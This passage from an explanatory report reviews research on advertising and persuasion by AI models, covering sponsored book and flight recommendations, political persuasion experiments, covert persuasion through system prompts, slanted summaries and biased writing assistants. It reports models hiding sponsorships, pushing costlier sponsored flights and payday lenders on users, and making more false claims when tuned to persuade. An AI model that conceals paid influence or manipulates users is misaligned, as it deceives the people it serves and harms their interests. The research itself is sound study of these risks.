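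Researchers have designed systems that would mix advertising and answers much more thoroughly. In one type, advertisers bid to influence each piece of text that the model produces, so the whole answer shifts in favour of the higher bidders. Qiu and Mei found no company that had publicly described selling influence over its answers this way, so the best evidence on the possible effects of paid influence within answers comes from experiments.

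### When the assistant does the selling

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Some used an ordinary search page, while others talked to an assistant running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or one of two Chinese models. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

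| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

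Putting the sponsored books first made little difference. On the search page, people chose them at a rate not significantly above the 20% expected by chance. Chat added only 4.4 points, which could be random variation. Telling the model to persuade raised the rate to 61%, with no significant differences among the five models. That is almost triple the search page's rate, but only because search placement barely worked in this experiment, so the comparison with 20% is easier to interpret.

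The models usually promoted sponsored books without lying about them. Fabrication was only about 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. The models wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book and often tailored the description to the reader. They added caveats and warnings to the other books far more often, or described them in a few flat phrases.

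Criticizing the alternatives seems to have worked better than praising the sponsored book. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model was particularly discouraging about the others. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, and a reader's hesitancy may have affected both the model's tactics and the reader's choice. But it suggests an auditor who looks only for excessive praise of sponsors would miss much of the bias.

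### What people noticed, and whether labels helped

Only 22.3% of the people in the ordinary persuasion group said they had noticed any bias. Those who did identified the books the model was promoting with about 80% accuracy. The overall accuracy in the table is much lower mainly because most people didn't suspect any bias, and Salvi and colleagues scored anyone who reported none as zero.

*Ads that Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied advertisements embedded in chatbot answers. According to Pouryousef and colleagues, it found that people often failed to recognise these advertisements, even when the answer disclosed them.

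In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the rate of sponsored choices was 55.5% among people who received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book, compared with 61.2% among those who had neither. The difference was not statistically significant, but labels could still be useful, since a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a range from a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase. The unlabelled group took part in January and the labelled group from February 9 to 11, just as OpenAI launched its advertisements, so publicity about advertising in assistants may have affected the second group. Still, more than half of the people who had a warning and could see the labels chose a sponsored book. A label discloses the payment but not any effort by the model to talk down the alternatives.

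When the researchers told the models to persuade subtly, sponsored choices fell to 40.7%. This roughly halved both the effect above chance and detection accuracy. An owner who feared exposure might accept a smaller effect in return for less detection, particularly since so few people noticed even the open persuasion.

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and 1.2 in the search group. Most people stood by their choices, which Salvi and colleagues take as evidence that the models produced real conviction.

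The result is less alarming if participants cared little which book they chose, and many probably did, since roughly two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. Sponsorship was also random, so the sponsored books suited readers about as well as the others did. The experiment shows that a model can redirect people between similar, cheap products, but not that it could get the same share of people to buy a worse car, for which they would be spending their own money and could look up reviews. However, a real advertiser would promote products to the people most likely to want them, which could make persuasion more effective than it was in the experiment.

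### Will a model favour a sponsor?

Salvi and colleagues ordered the models to persuade, while Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied what models do under a weaker instruction. They described seven conflicts of interest, such as recommending an expensive sponsored product over an equally good cheaper one, hiding a sponsored product's flaw, or sending users to a paid service for something the model could do itself. They tested 23 models, mostly as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt suggested giving priority to airlines that paid the site a commission, but left the decision to the model.

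In the main test, the user asked for a recommendation and the model chose between two flights, with the sponsored one costing nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In another test, the user asked to book a flight with a different airline, and Wu and colleagues counted how often models that mentioned the sponsored flight anyway did not say it was sponsored. The table gives averages for five of the models.

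| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when bringing up a sponsored flight |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

No model did well on both measures. Claude was the least likely of the five to recommend the expensive flight but almost never disclosed the sponsorship, while Grok did the reverse. As in the book experiment, outright lies were not the problem, since Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers.

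The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed wealthy (64.1% on average) than to those who seemed disadvantaged (48.6%). Users' messages suggested how well off they were through details such as their occupation. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 points for Claude Opus 4.5. The paper gives Gemini 3 Pro's gap as 47 points in one place and 57 in another. Wealthy travellers can more easily afford the sponsored flight, but they still gain nothing by paying twice as much.

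To separate the user's interest from the site's, Wu and colleagues repeated the test with exact figures for the user's wealth, from $400 to $200,000, and for the commission, from 1% to 20% of the fare. They fitted each model's choices to an equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) ÷ wealth + γ × commission

α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, β measures how much it takes the cost to the user into account, and γ measures how much it responds to the site's earnings. An extra $400 is everything that the poorest user has, but only 0.2% of the richest user's money. Most models responded to that difference, while the size of the commission had a less consistent effect. This suggests that the models were mostly following the suggestion to favour sponsors, and were not trying to make as much money for the site as possible.

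When the user could afford only the cheaper flight, models still recommended the sponsored one 21% of the time on average. The most serious failure came in a test where the user was in financial trouble and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, which charge very high rates for short-term loans, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the lenders, but the nine other models tested did so at least 60% of the time.

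Wu and colleagues instructed the models to favour sponsors, so their results do not show that ChatGPT, Gemini or any other assistant does so in ordinary use. OpenAI says that it gives its answering model no such instruction. The results apply more directly to a travel site or shop that rents a model and writes its own system prompt. A mild suggestion in that prompt could get many models to push the business's most profitable products. A manager might make much the same suggestion to a human sales assistant, but customers may expect an AI model to be more impartial, especially if they already use the same model at home.

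The rates may also depend on details of the test. Rewording the instruction made no significant difference, but telling GPT-5.1 to act only in the customer's interest often pushed its rate of sponsored recommendations above 90%. This is so contrary to the instruction that the model may have been reacting to the mention of a conflict rather than weighing it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that users can defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve models with a short request for a comparison table.

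### What separating advertisements from answers prevents

OpenAI promises "answer independence", meaning that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. If the system works as OpenAI describes, advertisers can't buy a mention in an answer, and the result of an ad auction doesn't directly affect the text. That would rule out the arrangement in both experiments, where the model giving the advice also had sponsors to promote. Users can also compare the answer with the advertisement, for example, when ChatGPT recommends one guesthouse and the box below it promotes another.

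Outsiders can confirm that the box is separate, but not that the answer is unaffected. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* makes this objection, pointing out that users can't inspect the training that might have tilted a response towards a product. Qiu and Mei give a definition that shows what an auditor would need to know. In slightly simplified notation, the commercial influence on a product x is

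influence = P(x | with the intervention) − P(x | without it)

where P is the probability that the assistant recommends x to a given user in a given conversation. Suppose a hotel appears in 12% of answers about walking holidays in Portugal, but would have appeared in 10% if advertising had played no part in building the assistant. The influence is 2 percentage points. An auditor can measure the 12% by asking the question thousands of times, but has no way to observe the 10%.

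Auditors could compare answers from free accounts with those from expensive subscriptions, which carry no advertisements. If both accounts used the same model, a difference might reveal advertisers' influence on the answers during a conversation. But if training had biased the model itself, both accounts would get the same biased answers, so the comparison would miss the bias. A better test would follow hundreds of brands over time and check whether, once a brand started advertising in ChatGPT, ChatGPT recommended it more often than similar brands that never advertised. Even this test could mislead, because a company that starts advertising in ChatGPT is probably also advertising elsewhere and collecting new reviews, which could lead ChatGPT to recommend it more often even if ChatGPT didn't favor its advertisers.

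Advertising could also influence answers even if every answer is honest, no advertiser asks for anything, and nobody breaks the rule against paid mentions. Conversations about travel and electronics attract advertisers, while conversations about disputing an eviction mostly don't. A company could reasonably assign more engineers to travel and electronics, and over several years its assistant would become much better at helping people shop than at helping them dispute an eviction.

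Advertising could also influence how an assistant continues a conversation. After explaining how to treat back pain, an assistant might offer to compare mattresses, which may be helpful but also creates a good opportunity for an advertisement. If a company tests two versions of a model and keeps the one that earns more, it may select for such offers without realizing it. Making time spent in the app a business goal could have a similar effect. OpenAI said in August that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had remained strong as advertising expanded, but it gave no figures. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used advertising revenue to choose between models.

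The boundary could also move. At the launch, OpenAI reserved the right to add formats and "build new ways for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT". Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, described this clause as a huge loophole. In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let users who click an advertisement start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors, according to the company's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. OpenAI also gave itself permission to change advertisers' headlines and translate their text, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026).

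Sponsored Agents are consistent with the promise of answer independence, because the user has left ChatGPT's own answer and knows that a business is paying. But they bring conversational persuasion into the product. The closest evidence of its effect comes from Salvi and colleagues' experiment, where more than half of the participants in the labelled group chose a sponsored book. The comparison is imperfect because that assistant offered books from many publishers and appeared to be helping the reader choose among them. People may be more guarded with an agent that openly represents one company.

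### Advertisements for AI agents

Some advertisements are now aimed at shopping agents, which are AI assistants that search, compare and sometimes buy on a person's behalf. These agents often get their information from outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a model call other companies' services. A tool can include paid items in its results. The model then selects what to pass on to the user, who never sees the original list.

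In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues checked 101,363 publicly accessible MCP servers for advertisements and found evidence of them on 579, or 0.57%. This count is a minimum because the researchers couldn't check servers that require a login, and it doesn't measure how many people use the tools. Many of the advertisements were affiliate links, which earn the tool's operator a commission when someone buys.

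Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements the researchers examined had an explicit "sponsored" label, and about 65% of the links hid where they led. The tools often returned different advertisements when the researchers' query suggested that the user wanted to buy something, but disclosed no more about them.

A label on a tool's result helps the user only if the model passes it on. In Wu and colleagues' tests, when models brought up a sponsored flight without being asked, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, although they had instructions to favour sponsors.

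The agent can respond to a label even if the user never sees it. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which a "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose a product. The effect was weaker when the system prompt described the agent as working for a booking platform. An honest label can therefore reduce a seller's sales, which gives tool operators a reason to leave it out. Rules aimed at advertising networks would miss many operators, because operators had inserted the advertisements themselves on about half of the 226 servers that returned them.

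## How far a model told to persuade can move political opinion

Telling a model to persuade greatly increased the number of people who chose sponsored e-books. Political opinions are a harder test of persuasion because people have often held them for years and already know some of the opposing arguments.

Researchers usually study this with survey experiments. People rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, some of them talk to a model that argues for it, and then everyone rates their agreement again. The persuasion effect is the difference in final average rating between those who talked to the model and a control group. If the model group averages 58 and the control group 50, the effect is 8 points.

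### The largest experiment

The biggest study of this kind is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in Science in December 2025. In it, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 positions on British political issues. The models ranged from small open ones that run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

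The average effect was 9.4 points, or 15.2 among people who disagreed with the position at the start. Some of this came from the conversation itself, since a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points and talking to the same model moved it 2.9 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but its experiments were smaller and could more easily have missed a difference of this size.

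Hackenburg and colleagues then varied the features of a model that might make it more persuasive, which they call levers.

| Lever | Change in the persuasion effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training by OpenAI | +3.5 |
| Open models: a second model picks the most persuasive reply | +2.3 |
| Commercial models: a second model picks the most persuasive reply | +0.6 |
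| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | +1.6 |
| Personal information about the user | +0.4 |
| Open models: training on the most persuasive past conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) |

The second model in the table is a reward model, which scores possible replies. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how much each person's opinion had changed. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose the one it predicted would change the person's mind the most. This raised the open models' average effect of 7.3 points by about a third. The 51% gain that Hackenburg and colleagues report for post-training is the largest they found.

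The best prompt, an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, raised the effect by 27%, from 8.3 points to 10.6. Techniques borrowed from psychology did less well, and two of them did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive: appealing to the listener's own moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader mostly listens and asks about personal experience.

No method of personalisation added more than a point to the models' persuasive effect, less than many people had feared. Depending on the test, the models had the person's starting opinion, their reasons for it and up to nine other details such as age and party. An assistant that has stored a year of someone's conversations has far more information, so the result may not hold for the most detailed personalisation an owner could attempt.

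### More claims, less accuracy

The methods that worked best all made the model produce more factual claims. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the study's conditions.

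Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 of these claims, after confirming that its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% as accurate, but claims made under the most persuasive settings were accurate less often. The share of accurate claims from the newer GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when the prompt asked for facts. The post-training that made this version more persuasive than its predecessor also cut its accuracy by about 12.5 percentage points.

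The false claims seem to be a by-product of the search for more material. When the researchers told one large open model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, suspects that a model pressed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

Even so, listeners can't be relied on to notice false claims. In a later study by some of the same researchers, whether people felt a persuader had lied had almost no relationship to the share of its claims that were false. The models in that study made about 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, which leaves a listener about 23 seconds to consider each one.

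In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the truth has an advantage by having models, which were allowed to lie, argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy ended up trusting AI more than those who heard the case against it. But when told to give only accurate information, the models were much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to do so. An accuracy rule would restrain an owner less on ordinary political questions, where, as Rand notes in Waldron's article, accurate claims can still mislead by omission.

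### Presidential candidates

A companion paper in Nature, "Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues", tested whether a model could change voters' opinions of candidates before three national elections. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the model was meant to be respectful and factual, and participants knew it would try to persuade them.

Two months before the 2024 US election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Waldron describes this as about four times the effect of advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him, though Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* puts that shift at more than two points.

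The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland in 2025, where the models moved supporters of the opposing candidate by about 10 points. Most Americans had heard about Trump for almost a decade, and earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite suggests that people are easier to persuade about candidates they know less well. A smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs found an effect of more than 10 points. Voters may therefore be easier to persuade about ballot measures and local races than about presidential elections.

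The comparison with advertising slightly favors the models, because a conversation takes far more of a voter's time than a television spot. The same caveat applies to *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which found that conversations with leading models had an average effect about 50% larger than that of short videos of human advocates. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the model.

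Facts mattered in the election experiments too, where the models became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. In all three countries, models arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the left-leaning one, despite instructions to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that persuasion can exploit imbalances in the information the models hold. Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, notes that right-leaning social media users also share more inaccurate information, and models learn from such text.

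### Models against paid experts

None of this shows whether a model is better than a good human persuader. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten UK policy questions in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and tried to help the humans perform at their best. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the questions themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

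| Persuader | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online survey workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a tournament of 1,154 survey workers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They started making more factual claims, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

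Speed explains most of the gap. The models wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than the coached debaters. An AI model therefore doesn't need special insight into people to beat an expert in a text conversation. A canvasser might do better in person, where nobody can speak that fast.

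### How long the effects last

After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the Science study, and about a third of the effect remained in the US election experiment. In the contest with experts, the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, usually ten. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

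So one conversation in January would do little to change a vote in November, but one in the last week of a campaign could still have most of its effect on election day. The part of the effect that lasts also counters one criticism of these experiments, that participants just tell researchers what they seem to want to hear, because people would have little reason to keep doing that ten months later.

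### Are opinions a good guide to behaviour?

Moving a slider on a survey has no consequences for the participant. Rand said that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a different voting intention after the conversation, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, but none of these studies observed how anyone voted.

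The best evidence on real behaviour comes from Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Models tried to persuade people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required participants to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the campaign. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

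Prompting the model to use information changed opinions most, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. It still raised the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 points for a prompt that combined all the strategies. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

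This makes it risky to convert opinion points into votes. A model might soften opponents' views without changing how any of them vote, or raise turnout among one side's supporters without changing anyone's opinion. An owner who wanted to help a party might find raising turnout easier, and opinion surveys wouldn't show it. Signing a petition during a paid survey is also much easier than voting, so the effect on voting may differ in size.

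### When the user chooses the subject

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a subject the researchers had picked. Few people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a machine, and those who would are probably the most interested in politics and the hardest to persuade. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, warns that AI's ability to persuade may be difficult to turn into real influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies.

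That absence is weaker evidence than it seems, because a shift of a point or two among one assistant's users would be very hard to detect in election results. Campaigns have also only just begun trying to persuade voters with AI. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported shortly before the November midterms that campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages, mostly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them.

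In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something much closer to what an owner might do. They built an assistant with web search, voice and a choice of DeepSeek or Claude models, and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into groups. From August 5 to September 28, 2026, the assistant secretly argued against one group's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They instructed it in its system prompt to raise the subject only when it fitted naturally into the conversation. The other users had an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of these users had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

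Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (roughly 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100), which was barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations (roughly 12 points). The conversation's effect is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found with experts and AI, so these voters and models were not unusual. If the question had been on a ballot, the covert campaign would have changed the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point, and the conversation by about 21.

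The covert campaign failed partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the argument. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news summary and suggested financial topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered it. Even those who encountered it were not much affected. Adjusting for people who never saw the argument only doubled the estimate to 0.068, and users whose conversations gave the assistant more chances to make the argument were no more persuaded than the rest. The assistant typically devoted 54 words to basic income in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one.

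Users in the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it any less during the study, but the researchers were paying them for ten conversations a week.

An earlier test on the same platform, run before the main one, gave a less reassuring result. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with the assistant, which secretly presented a favourable view to some and a balanced view to others. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A hidden instruction can therefore work reasonably well once someone wants to talk about the subject, but the assistant couldn't create that interest without revealing its bias.

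Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in talk about money and work. They expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. However, they changed only the system prompt and kept the instruction mild, and their participants knew they might encounter persuasive material. An owner could train the model to be more persuasive, or target people who raise an issue themselves, though such conversations are a small share of the total. About 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

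Most of the experiments also lack an opponent, whereas voters in a real campaign hear from the other side, from friends and from the news. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse the effect of a model promoting a conspiracy theory. But someone has to know a correction is needed, which is difficult when the original message came in a private conversation.

### What an owner could do with these methods

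Post-training is the most powerful way to make a model more persuasive, and the owner controls it out of public view. The two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, slightly more than the gain Hackenburg and colleagues predicted from using a hundred times as much computing power. Their study contains no evidence that OpenAI was trying to make the newer version more persuasive. A company could make its model more persuasive by accident, while training it to give fuller and more confident answers, and only later realise that this was useful.

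Owners also decide what their models will refuse to argue. In their study of experts, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this gives the suppliers of models power even if every campaign can rent the same one. Suppose a model writes a forceful case for one party's tax plan but adds caveats to the other's. Both campaigns have paid for the same service, but the owner has helped one of them without sending voters any messages. The owner can do this without covert conversations with users, so the weak results of Velez and colleagues' campaign are little evidence of how well it would work.

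Groups other than the owners of AI assistants can also make models persuasive. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o when a reward model selected its replies. Beckwith concludes in *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots* that small open models can rival the leading ones after post-training. A political party or a foreign government could use this method without any AI company's permission, and no company's rules on accuracy or political neutrality would apply.

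Copying it would still take some effort, because the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained on tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions the researchers had measured before and after. A group with a persuasive model would also have to get voters to talk to it, whereas the owner of a popular assistant already has users who ask it questions.

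## Influence from summaries, writing help and voting advice

The covert campaign against basic income achieved little, partly because the assistant had to wait for the subject to come up. When users raise a political subject themselves, the assistant does not have to wait, and it may not need to argue at all. Its choice of facts and wording could be enough to change what someone thinks.

Much political use of AI is probably of this kind. The newsletter Anchor Change reported a poll of voters who had used AI for political information or might do so. Their most common purposes were summarising news or political topics (44%) and checking claims (43%).

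### Summaries of history

For *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and a series of student protests in 1968 that demanded teaching on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

Some participants read text from Wikipedia. The rest read summaries by GPT-4o, which wrote either in its default style, as a "historian and teacher", or from a liberal or conservative point of view that the researchers gave it. All the AI summaries were accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

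| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Groups with a significant shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | None separately, only all readers together |
| GPT-4o, liberal prompt | 3.67 | +0.21 | Liberals, moderates and conservatives |
| GPT-4o, conservative prompt | 3.36 | −0.11 | Conservatives |

The default wording therefore had about half the effect of a deliberately liberal one. On a scale from 0 to 100, its effect would be 2.5 points, compared with 9.4 for a nine-minute conversation with a model told to persuade. Shu and colleagues describe this shift as a move from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound larger than it was, because the two averages happen to fall on either side of 3.5.

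It is also unclear whom the default summaries influenced. A further analysis found moderate evidence that they had no effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analysed separately. A shift this small is easy to miss in a third of the sample, so the overall result could still be right. But it is much less certain than the result for the liberal prompt, which moved all three groups by similar amounts.

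The conservative prompt moved conservatives by 0.17 and had no detectable effect on anyone else. Shu and colleagues suggest that the instruction may have conflicted with GPT-4o's training. If so, an owner could more easily push a model further in the direction it already leans than reverse that lean.

The comparison shows that GPT-4o's account of these events had a more liberal effect than Wikipedia's, but not that Wikipedia is neutral. In supplementary tests, GPT-4o also tended to give a liberal framing to similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans, even without being told to write as a historian. Newer models may frame such events differently.

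### Asking a slanted model for information

Chatbot users, unlike readers of a summary, can ask questions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Republicans and Democrats talk to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some participants got a version with hidden instructions to be liberal or conservative, and others got one without them. In one task, participants learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. They mostly used the model like a search engine. About 81% began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion.

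On subjects that conservatives usually support, the conservative model made Democrats more favourable than the neutral model did, and the liberal model made members of both parties less favourable. On subjects that liberals usually support, the conservative model reduced support in both parties, but the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral model had already moved both parties in the liberal direction. It may have a default slant like GPT-4o's, or people may find multifamily housing, one of the subjects, appealing once someone explains it.

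Participants also acted as a city mayor, dividing money among four services and then revising the budget after feedback from the model. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7% and raised spending on veterans by 5.5%. Republicans who used the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6% and raised education by 5.0%. Nearly half of the participants asked the model for its opinion, so the task was closer to getting advice than to looking something up.

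Fisher and colleagues wrote a strong bias into the assistant's instructions, so their experiment measures what an operator could do with a system prompt. It provides little evidence about how much an assistant's default answers influence people.

### Writing with a biased assistant

A slanted suggestion can also end up in the user's own writing. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favored one side. These suggestions affected both the opinions in their posts, as assessed by independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

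Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, Jakesch and four colleagues followed this with two more experiments, published in Science Advances in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 as they typed, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. Each suggestion was about 24 words long and in favour of testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments, then wrote without help.

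The people who saw the biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than the control group on a five-point scale. That is up to 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, about the same shift as an openly persuasive conversation produces. The suggestions also shifted opinions more than the list of arguments did, so new information can't explain the whole effect. About 30% of the people who saw suggestions read them but accepted none, and their opinions shifted too.

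The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks in advance, so it could track how each person's views changed. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*. Participants' opinions again moved towards the model's side, while the control group's did not move.

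Williams-Ceci says the experiments were not designed to find the mechanism, but offers several possibilities. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. Or the model's arguments may come to mind more easily when they take the survey. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people using an opinionated writing assistant, suggests that the influence begins earlier, when people are coming up with ideas. Writers shifted from searching their own memories for ideas to judging and expanding the ideas on the screen. Someone who rejects a suggestion about the deterrent effect of executions is still thinking about deterrence, and may never consider wrongful convictions.

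The main weakness is that the suggestions were long and consistently one-sided. Short email completions, such as adding "hearing from you" after "I look forward to", leave much less room for an argument. The researchers also measured only short-term changes, so the shift may have faded within days.

### Editing other people's posts

AI writing help can slant a text even when the model is told to preserve its meaning. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from five families to turn human-written arguments on 13 contested topics into posts, or to improve human-written posts on those topics, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. LinkedIn offered a similar writing tool for more than two years.

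A set of classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the bias was the edited text's score minus the original's. The main analysis left out edits that reversed the writer's position, because few people would publish those. Google's Gemma 3 12B moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The other models behaved similarly, apart from a few cases where the bias was too small to detect.

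Some of this shift may come from a general tendency to make posts more favourable to their topic, rather than from political bias. The posts' topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and a model that makes posts more favourable to both gives neither party much advantage. But a model's own leanings also seem to matter. Models that expressed more support for a position when asked directly tended to push edits further in that direction, with a moderate correlation of 0.41. Atheism was again an exception. The models expressed support for it but edited posts against it, so a test that only asked for their opinions would have predicted the wrong bias on this topic.

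Tsirtsis and colleagues then worked out what such edits could do in a social network. In their model, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and the opinions they see from others:

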